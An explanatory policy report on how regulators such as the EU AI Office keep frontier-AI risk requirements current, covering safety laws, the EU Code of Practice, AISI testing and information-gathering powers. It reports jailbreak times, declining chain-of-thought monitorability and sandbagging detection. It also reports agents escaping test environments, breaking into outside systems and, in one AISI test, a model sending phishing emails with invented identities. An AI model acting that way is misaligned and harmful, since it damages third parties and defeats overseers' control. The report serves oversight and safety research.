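# Can regulators keep AI risk-management requirements current as the state of the art improves?

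## What has to be kept current, and how fast it changes

AI risk management means finding out what harm an AI model could cause and then reducing the likelihood and severity of that harm to an acceptable level. Makers of medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants have long done the same for their products. Developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones available, do most of this work themselves, and since 2024 the European Union and several American states have passed laws that require it. Developers keep changing their methods because the models keep changing, but the laws stay the same until someone amends them.

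*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into five stages, adapted from the international standard ISO 31000. In the planning stage, the developer decides what the model is for, who will use it and how much risk it is willing to accept. It then identifies risks by listing ways the model could cause harm, such as helping a person without scientific training to make a biological weapon. Next it analyses each risk, largely by testing the model. It then compares the results with the limits it set at the start. Where a risk is too high, it applies mitigations, measures that lower the likelihood or severity of harm, and it must judge the remaining risk before deciding whether to release the model. Most standards add activities that run alongside these stages, such as monitoring and reporting, and the new AI laws add a duty to report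 serious incidents to the authorities.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models in several ways. It gives a model sets of questions, asks it to write long laboratory protocols, and has it attack a simulated computer network, called a cyber range, without human help. Experts also pose as attackers and try to get past the model's defences. Other tests compare people who have a model's help with people who do not. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes one such comparison, in which people without a scientific background who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol compared with people who had only the internet.

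Mitigations are just as varied. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, run a second model that watches conversations and blocks harmful output, ban abusive accounts, or limit who may use the model at all. It can also protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. AI companies usually call the measures against misuse "safeguards". Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which describes how they assess risks and which mitigations they apply at each level of risk.

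Best practice means the methods that competent developers generally agree to use well at a given time. The state of the art is the most advanced set of methods available at that time, which only one company may be using; the EU's Code of Practice uses the term for something beyond best practice. A legal requirement is whatever a developer must do to avoid a penalty. Some developers' safeguards are much stronger than others'. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. With the results, FAR.AI published a proposed minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already run in their products. The standard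 is an attempt to write down best practice, but FAR.AI cannot enforce it.

Update lag is the time between when someone shows that a better practice works and when regulated companies must use it or something as good. A regulator that wants to keep its requirements current tries to shorten this lag without requiring practices that turn out not to work.

### The laws and public bodies

The EU's AI Act, enacted in June 2024, places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model qualifies if its training took at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these providers, can also designate models trained with less computation. Providers must evaluate such models, assess and mitigate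 their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the Act words these four duties broadly, without specific compliance measures.

The detail is in the Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary code that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show by other adequate means that it complies. The EU has expected signatories to follow the Code since August 2025, and the Commission is due to begin enforcement in August 2026, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a reference for laboratory staff from the non-profit evaluator METR (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

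California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. Kodama and Chen put the maximum fine for breaking that framework at $1 million per violation. The law requires reports of critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers.

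New York's RAISE Act closely resembles California's SB 53, but it requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

By June 2026, Illinois had approved its own law, SB 315. It has a similar structure but requires developers to use third-party evaluators. Legislators in California and New York considered that requirement and then removed it from their bills, according to CSIS.

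Two public bodies test models but don't regulate developers. AISI, founded in 2023, is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By late 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, some of them before release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for such early access.

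### The pacing problem

These laws face a difficulty that David Collingridge described for new technologies in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody can predict its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended keeping decisions reversible and the consequences of mistakes small, so that society could learn by trial and error.

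Larry Downes set out a related idea, the "pacing problem", in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009). He argued that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps. Collingridge was concerned with when to first intervene, but the pacing problem continues after a regulator has intervened, since a law that fitted the technology when it passed may fit it badly two years later.

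Frontier AI presents both at once, because each new generation of models brings back some of the early uncertainty. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued for treating the field separately, partly because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and developers may not detect them before release. They called for standard-setting processes that could revise standards fast enough to keep pace. It was hard to say in 2023 how fast that would have to be, but there is now a record to measure it by, at least for safeguards, tests and monitoring.

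### Safeguards

AISI measures the strength of a safeguard by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguard that works across a range of forbidden requests. Its trends report compares two leading systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, on requests related to biological misuse. The experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first system and more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long, for the second. In the meantime, several companies had added layers of defence and put more work into finding and repairing weaknesses. A requirement that treated the first system's safeguards as adequate would have been out of date within six months.

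The comparison covers two systems and one of the most heavily defended kinds of misuse, and AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested. Progress was much slower for other developers and kinds of misuse. Speaking in *State of Jailbreaks* in December 2025, an AISI researcher said that getting past safeguards took about 30 minutes for some developers' latest models, about five hours for others', and around 10 minutes for less well-defended kinds of request. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that AISI had needed six hours to defeat the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against malicious cyber requests. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. The six-hour figure concerns a different kind of misuse from the seven-hour one, so the two do not form a trend. But within weeks of the test, the safeguards in use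 were no longer the ones AISI had measured, which shows how quickly an assessment can go out of date.

More capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. AISI compared models' general capability with their resistance to attack and found almost no correlation (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. This helps to explain the spread in FAR.AI's results. The leading developers had moved the state of the art well ahead, but two direct competitors, Google and xAI, had not followed, and their models failed the test. Both companies had signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code, although the Commission could not yet enforce it.

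Any developer's safeguards can also contain a danger only for a limited time. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are much harder to safeguard because users run them outside the developer's control. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Strong safeguards on the leading closed models therefore give society some months to prepare, and a regulator that takes two years to require them will miss most of the benefit for that generation of models.

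### Tests

Tests become outdated in a different way. A test of dangerous capabilities is useful while some models pass it and others fail. Once the strongest models pass every time, it can show only that they have reached a certain level, not how far they exceed it.

This happened to AISI's cyber ranges within a year. In December 2025, AISI reported that frontier models still struggled with realistic multi-step attacks. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, and took five months to design, build and secure. Engadget's *OpenAI's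 GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), AISI reported that both models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

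Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats about the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and the network was small and unlike those of most real organisations. A misconfiguration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result is therefore poor evidence about what would happen to a well-defended company, but much better evidence about how quickly a test can become outdated, since five months of specialist work produced a test that two models beat the first time it was used. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

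AISI's estimates of the general trend have also become outdated. AISI measures how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that models can complete half the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, though it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027, about eighteen months later. Over those eighteen months, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about fivefold at the first rate and about fifteenfold at the second.

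How testers run a test matters almost as much as the test itself. AISI's staff once spent two weeks improving the software around a single model, including its instructions and tools, and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points without changing the model itself. Two developers could therefore both truthfully report that they had tested for cyber capability, even if one had seriously underestimated its model. Good testing takes time and money, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described evaluators who were running short of both, as computing costs rose and models became harder to measure.

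### Monitoring

A monitoring method that works now may stop working, whereas the other methods have so far either improved or needed replacing with harder versions. Developers increasingly deploy models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. A monitor is a second system, often another AI model, that reads the agent's actions, and often its chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before acting), and can block harmful steps. Monitoring the chain of thought depends on the agent writing down its real reasoning in a form the monitor can follow, and there is no guarantee that future models will.

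In May 2026 AISI published a report, based partly on interviews with 25 experts, on how this kind of oversight could degrade. AISI then used its tests of unreleased frontier models to track the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving agent. By December it had found that many of them were weakening, some faster than it had anticipated (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). This finding concerns the conditions under which monitors work and does not measure how often they now miss something. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still treats it as a matter for oversight generally, because developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will behave as intended.

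An earlier sign came from work on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. AISI had seen models do this only when told to. It tried to detect sandbagging by reading the models' output and by examining their internal activity. Both methods were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task.

A safeguard that stops working is a harder case for a regulator than one that improves. Companies can adopt a newer safeguard even if the law does not require it. But if the law requires a form of monitoring that no longer works, companies must keep paying for it, and both they and the regulator may believe they are protected when they are not.

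### Which practices change and which do not

Much of risk management has hardly changed in the same period. In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues proposed a first set of safety standards, under which frontier developers should assess risks before release, let outside experts examine the model, decide how to release it based on the assessed risk, and keep watching for new information afterwards. Three years later CSIS compared nine frameworks and found four duties in all of them that closely resemble the 2023 list: to adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and mitigate them. Most also included incident reporting and some protection for whistleblowers.

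Some of that stability comes from overlap among the people involved, since people who talk to one another tend to produce similar lists. CSIS points out that the same few companies, academics and civil society groups took part in many of these efforts. For example, Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported an earlier California bill and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another of the Code's working groups and co-wrote California's report on frontier AI policy. But the duties on these lists would probably last anyway, because they depend very little on how a model works.

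Requirements for assigned responsibility rarely need updating. The Code of Practice calls on signatories to give their risk staff independence and adequate resources, and to keep channels open for employees who want to raise concerns. This would have been sound advice for a chemical plant in 1980, and a new model release doesn't make it less sound. Incident reporting is similar. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The Code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, as Kodama and Chen set out. Whether these periods are too long is debatable, but they will be no more out of date next year.

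Independent review belongs in the same group, even though legislators still disagree about it. Illinois requires it, and so does the Code, except when a model is similarly safe to an existing one or no qualified evaluator is available. California and New York require only disclosure. The dispute is about cost and who should check whom, which better models won't settle, so the requirement could change for political reasons even if technical progress doesn't make it outdated.

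The methods for meeting these duties change within months, including which tests to run and how hard to push the model, which safeguards to apply and how strong they must be, and what a monitor can still detect. Some requirements combine durable and fast-changing parts. Independent review is durable, but the Code also recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model before release, and whether that is enough depends on how long a good test takes at the time. Rules about which models a law covers can also become outdated. An early version of the RAISE Act singled out distilled models, small models that learn from the output of larger ones, probably because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a striking example in January 2025. Legislators later removed the reference, and CSIS suggests they saw that a different technique could produce small, powerful models that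 the wording would miss.

Keeping rules current is a problem mainly for the fast-changing methods, because a rule about them can lose its effect while companies still obey it. Suppose that in early 2026 a legislature had required developers to run The Last Ones before each release. By December every developer could still have complied, and the compliance reports would have looked the same as before, but the test would not have distinguished a model that could break into a weakly defended network from one that could break into Zero Energy. This can hardly happen with a reporting deadline, which a company either meets or misses.

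Experts agree least about the methods that change quickly. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI. They also note that most existing AI risk-management standards predate general-purpose models and address systems that do one kind of task. Regulators that want to require good tests or safeguards therefore often have no settled standard to copy.

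For now, California leaves the choice of methods to the companies. SB 53 binds a large developer to its own published framework, so the methods the law enforces change as soon as the developer rewrites that framework. If a company adopts better methods promptly, the requirements can update with almost no lag. But a company can weaken its commitments just as quickly, and a regulator can tell whether a change is an improvement only if it knows what good practice currently is.

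## How a regulator finds out what good practice is

The companies that build frontier models have most of the knowledge about how to test and safeguard them. A regulator can learn what they know in several ways, from reading what they publish to having outside experts work in the companies' offices for months. A regulator usually learns more with closer access, but with almost every method, company staff still decide what to measure and record.

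### Published frameworks and system cards

Anyone can read the safety frameworks that developers publish and the system cards (or model cards) that they release with a new model to describe its tests and results. Comparing these documents is the easiest way to find out which practices exist.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, grades the frameworks of the twelve companies that had kept a promise, made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, to publish one. It uses 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase like "we may consider".

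Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework matching the highest company score on each criterion would get 54%, three times the median.

| Part of risk management | Median | Best single company | Best elements combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
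| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

A regulator that copied the leader would therefore fall 20 points short of what the industry has collectively put in writing. Taking each part from the company that did best on it would help only a little. The four parts count equally, so OpenAI's first two and Anthropic's last two would together score about 38%. The rest of the gain comes from single provisions in frameworks that are otherwise weak. Meta scored 15% on governance, but it had the best account of how its models could lead to a catastrophe, with concrete scenarios such as a fully automated attack on a well-protected corporate network. xAI scored 5% on risk treatment but came second on those scenarios. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four kinds of risk that the graders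 looked for.

The UK government had tried a simpler kind of pooling for the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* collected practices that some companies already used and others that academics and civil society groups were still considering.

Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, so a score of 54% is low only by the standards of much older industries. The scores also need caution because SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and Anthropic has rewritten its framework since the grading. More importantly, the scores measure what companies promise, not whether or how well they do it. A company can define a danger threshold but set it far too high. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A company may also do more than it publishes, and an outside reader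 cannot tell which is the case.

For governance, a regulator can also look outside the AI industry. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) takes the Code's rules on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, compares them with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into a checklist. The same approach would help much less with risk analysis, where even the best elements combined reached only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary practices may still be in development.

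### Reports that the law requires

The AI Office gets more information from companies than the public does. Under Measure 1.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that covers systemic risk, signatories must give the Office access to the unredacted version of their framework, and of every update, within five business days of confirming it. Each update must include a changelog that explains what changed and why. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened from one version to the next, and without changelogs they could not easily tell a reasonable adjustment from a retreat.

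A company must also write a Model Report before it puts a model on the market, and give the AI Office access to the report by the time of release. It may redact only what national security law requires it to. The company may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim version without delay.

In the Model Report, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It must include all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk and explain how it ran and scored each test. It must also describe the mitigations and their limits, and outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, a company must update the report at least every six months, with a few exceptions. It must do so sooner if something undermines its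 reasoning, such as a serious incident or a material improvement in evaluation methods.

For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for many more. This small requirement is especially useful for judging practice because the samples help explain the scores. A low score on a hacking test might mean that the model can't hack, or that it ran out of time or had the wrong tools, and someone who reads the transcripts can often see which. Random selection also stops a company from showing only its best examples, though the company still chooses which tests to run.

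The independent experts who chaired the drafting of this chapter expected the reports to give the AI Office information that nobody else has. The AI Office can compare the unpublished methods of several competitors, which no company can do. But EU confidentiality rules protect what companies submit, so if the AI Office finds an excellent method in one company's report, it may not be free to describe that method to the others.

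### Requests for information

A report covers only what its template requires, so the regulator has to ask for any other information. The AI Office did this informally at first, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as a "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where they are not enough.

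Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but that must be wrong, since the press had reported them by 26 August.

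The requests covered safety and security, as well as copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, described the safety and security questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give to external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. The copyright and training data questions went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal queries. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

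Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the safety questions, but she confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. She said others got no request because her staff had already been in close contact with them for months. The requests therefore seem to have filled gaps in what the AI Office had learned from talking to companies, so they do not show which companies it considers the worst.

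A formal request lets the regulator choose the subject and put the same question to several competitors, which makes their answers easier to compare. Companies also have a reason to be accurate, because a provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq. But the company still writes the answer, and the regulator has to know enough to ask a good question. The AI Office was still analysing the safety answers in November and had not published them, so outsiders cannot yet judge how much it learned.

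### Incidents, insiders and complaints

Incident reports show where a company's practice failed in use, and a company is unlikely to describe such failures in its framework. The Code requires an initial report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. This report covers the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The analysis of root causes, including any mitigation that failed, can come later. The company must send further information every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A regulator may therefore wait months after the incident for the root-cause analysis, which would be the most useful part for learning about good practice.

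Regulators could learn as much from near misses, where something went wrong without causing serious harm, as from serious incidents, and near misses happen more often. The Code does not require companies to report them separately. The AI Office learns of them mainly when a company mentions them as background in a serious incident report, or revises its framework or Model Report because of them.

A company can report only what it has noticed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs, apparently in response, and found three previously unnoticed cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems.

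On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Explaining the decision to journalists in Lisbon, Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that these did not give an overall picture (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The new questions asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices as a result. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the AI Office also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor. That question concerns the state of the art itself, and shows that an incident can lead a regulator to a subject it might otherwise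 have missed.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the duty to report covers cases like these. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so some experts think the duty does not apply when a model escapes from a test. Hardwareluxx reports that a Commission official said it does apply if the escape affects the EU market. If those experts are right, the AI Office has no firm legal right to reports of some of the most informative incidents.

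Employees can fill some of these gaps, because they know about tests that a company ran but did not report, or warnings that managers ignored. In July 2025 the chairs of the Code's safety chapter recommended a dedicated channel for employees. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the AI Office launched one when enforcement began, along with a complaint tool and a channel for businesses that build products on other companies' models. Such businesses can see how a model behaves in daily use, and a well-supported complaint from one can give the AI Office grounds to open an inquiry.

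A company does not control what whistleblowers tell a regulator, but the regulator doesn't either. People come forward when something is wrong, so the regulator learns a lot about bad practice at a few companies but little about good practice. A disclosure is most useful as a lead that the regulator can follow up with a formal request.

### The regulator's own tests

A public body that tests models itself doesn't have to rely on the results a company reports. AISI has learned most of what it knows this way. Companies give it access voluntarily, but it designs its own experiments and keeps its own records.

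An accident in July 2026 showed why this kind of knowledge is useful. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that agents took 19 unauthorised actions during AISI's own cyber tests, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it invented identities and sent phishing emails to try to get malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI noticed unusual traffic leaving its network and contained the incident in about an hour.

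The episode embarrassed AISI, whose own containment had failed. But because AISI had run the tests, it could count exactly what had happened and publish the figures a week later. In November the Commission, despite its legal powers, was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had.

AISI is in a weaker position than the AI Office in two ways. A company can refuse AISI access to a model, delay it or limit it to certain versions. Tests also reveal little about how well a company protects the model's weights or who inside the company can stop a release. The EU's Model Reports cover both subjects, so each body lacks much of the information the other has.

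The AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate models itself, but it had apparently not done so by late November 2026. Uuk describes an open letter from that time in which several civil society groups urged the office to follow its information requests with evaluations. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, has become the office's Lead Scientific Adviser and will support its work on testing. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, advises both the office and national authorities. Because its members follow the field, they could tell the office whether a method in a company's report is ordinary or advanced, which is hard to judge from the report alone. But the panel first met only shortly before enforcement began, so it has little track record.

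Public testers also learn from each other. The EU, the UK, the US and seven other countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that work on AI evaluation. In July 2026 the network finished its first guidance on good practice, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which is for third-party evaluators. According to AISI, members also met in Seoul that month to compare tools and discuss the difficulties of evaluating agents. A regulator can learn from this exchange how to test well without depending on the companies it supervises.

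### Evaluators inside companies

The Code already gives outside evaluators some access to models on the market, unless a model is similar in safety to an earlier one. A signatory must let an adequate number of evaluators use the most capable version for free, read its chain of thought where there is one, and try the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for what they publish, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. However, the company sets the criteria for choosing the evaluators, and they don't see much of the organisation beyond the model.

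Embedded evaluation goes further. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, defines it as giving qualified independent evaluators "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. These evaluators could read incident logs, examine models that the provider uses only internally, and hear about a new training method in advance. They could also learn which tests the provider considered but rejected, information it might never include in its written reports.

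Much about how this would work is still undecided. The AI Office has invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027. Its list of questions covers what access evaluators should have and for how long, who should judge whether they are qualified, and when a company may delay or redact their findings. It also covers whether individual evaluators should rotate, since people who work beside a company's staff for a year may start to see things as the staff do.

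The rules on publication matter most for a regulator. An embedded evaluator may know more about a company's practice than any official does, but that helps the regulator only if the evaluator is free to share it. If the company can remove whatever it likes from the final report, it controls what the regulator reads. The AI Office has raised the partial remedy of having reports indicate what the company removed and whether the removals affect the conclusions.

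### What companies choose not to measure

The main objection to relying on these channels is that a regulator sees only what companies choose to measure. The signatories of the open letter that Uuk describes, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, make part of this argument. They say that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for example about computing power and evaluation results.

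Checking companies' claims would catch false ones, but it would not identify a needed test that no company had run. For example, Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve frameworks commits the company to a process for discovering kinds of risk that are not already on its list, and every company scored 10% or less on this criterion. A regulator that defined good practice as the best of what companies already do would have almost nothing to require here, although the gap may be one of the most serious in the industry.

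*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* uses "supervision" to mean that a government gives its regulatory staff both information-gathering powers and significant discretion. Bank supervisors have long worked this way. A supervisor of AI companies could ask why a developer had not run a certain test, look at how a competitor handles the same risk, and press the developer to try the competitor's approach and report back, so the developer would no longer decide alone what to measure.

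One article argues that governments should use supervision only when no other form of regulation can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the risks of giving public servants discretion, and supervision can achieve it. The article argues that supervising frontier AI developers meets all three conditions.

The argument is strong for the fast-changing methods but much weaker for duties such as reporting deadlines, where discretion would only add uncertainty. Discretion also has risks. The AI Office's dialogues are confidential and it has not named the companies it sent safety questions to, so outsiders can hardly tell whether its staff ask hard questions or have grown too close to the companies. Publishing the questions, even without the answers, would help them judge.

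Effective supervision depends largely on whether the supervisors know the field well enough to notice what is missing. In July 2025, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter doubted that the AI Office was ready for this. They wrote that its staff were excellent but too few, and faced so many urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. The chairs asked for a unit devoted solely to that work. A later report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, also found the planned staffing inadequate. The AI Office has since made some progress in following the field. In November 2026, it presented its advisory forum with a review of recent technical developments, including new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

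## Deciding when a practice is ready to be required

Once a regulator knows which methods exist, it has to decide how advanced a method to require of every company. Requiring only what most companies already do changes very little, but requiring the newest method may demand something that only one laboratory has made work, or that later turns out not to work. Lawmakers in other technical fields have faced this choice for decades, and a German case about a nuclear reactor set out the options clearly.

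### Three levels in German law

In December 1972, German authorities granted the first construction permit for a nuclear plant at Kalkar, a fast breeder reactor that would produce plutonium. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act required every precaution necessary in light of existing science and technology. One court that heard the case thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous plant. The German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) and described three levels at which a law can set a technical requirement.

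The least demanding level is the generally recognised rules of technology. Officials and judges only have to find out what most practitioners think, which is fairly easy. But the law lags behind, because a method has to spread through the industry before it counts as generally recognised.

A law can instead refer to the state of technology, much as pollution law does when it requires "best available techniques". A method can then qualify before most of the industry has accepted it or confirmed it in practice. But officials and courts then have to establish for themselves whether the method works, often while experts still disagree.

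The Atomic Energy Act used the most demanding level, the state of science and technology. At this level, current scientific knowledge determines which precautions are necessary, and the authority must refuse the licence if engineers cannot yet build them. The regulator must follow research as well as industry, and must often judge findings before scientists have settled them.

The court saw good reasons for the Act's open wording, holding that rigid rules would impede technical development and be a "regression at the expense of safety". But open wording moves the work of keeping a requirement current from parliament to the licensing authority and, if someone sues, to the courts. German courts leave most of the assessment to the authority and check mainly whether it had enough data and took account of the science of the time. The more demanding the level, the more a regulator needs staff who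 can make that assessment.

Even the most demanding level does not require zero risk. The German Federal Constitutional Court accepted that an authority could license a plant without being absolutely certain that it would cause no future damage, but the worse the possible harm, the less likely it had to be. The same reasoning would justify stricter requirements for safeguards against biological weapons than for safeguards against spam.

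### What the EU's Code asks for

The glossary in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's Code of Practice defines best practice as whatever providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best ways to assess and mitigate those risks at a given time. It defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

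Best practice in this sense resembles Germany's generally recognised rules, but far fewer people decide what it is, and they have more at stake. The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed the duties would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. If most of those providers accept a weak method as the best available, it counts as best practice, even if outside experts think it is poor.

The Code therefore usually sets a higher standard. In its opening principles, signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art". They may use a less advanced method only if it can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. For example, a developer whose model fails even simple biology questions would not need to run a long trial with human participants to show that the model can't help someone build a weapon.

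Signatories may also depart from the usual methods to use a more efficient one. If a provider can demonstrate that the alternative is at least as safe, the Code treats it as an advance in the state of the art that deserves consideration for wider use. The provider must justify its choice by keeping a record of its reasons and showing it to the AI Office on request.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter sets a minimum standard far beyond current industry practice, so the EU has already decided to require more than most companies do. But the Code doesn't specify who decides what counts as the forefront when companies and outside experts disagree.

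The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), which summarises a memo written with Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that a claim to advance the state of the art should count only if it stands up to peer review, independent reproduction or structured questioning of experts. Acceptance by providers would not be enough. Anyone could advance the state of the art, including academics and civil society groups. The AI Office would assess the claims, with the Scientific Panel's help where necessary, and keep a register of the measures that currently qualify.

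Under this proposal, a measure would also have to be technically feasible. This is close to the German "state of technology" standard, since a safeguard that nobody can yet build would not qualify. Another provision of the Code is closer to the rule for nuclear plants. If a model's systemic risks are not acceptable, the signatory must add mitigations and assess the risks again, so even the best existing safeguard may not be enough. Its weakness is that each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

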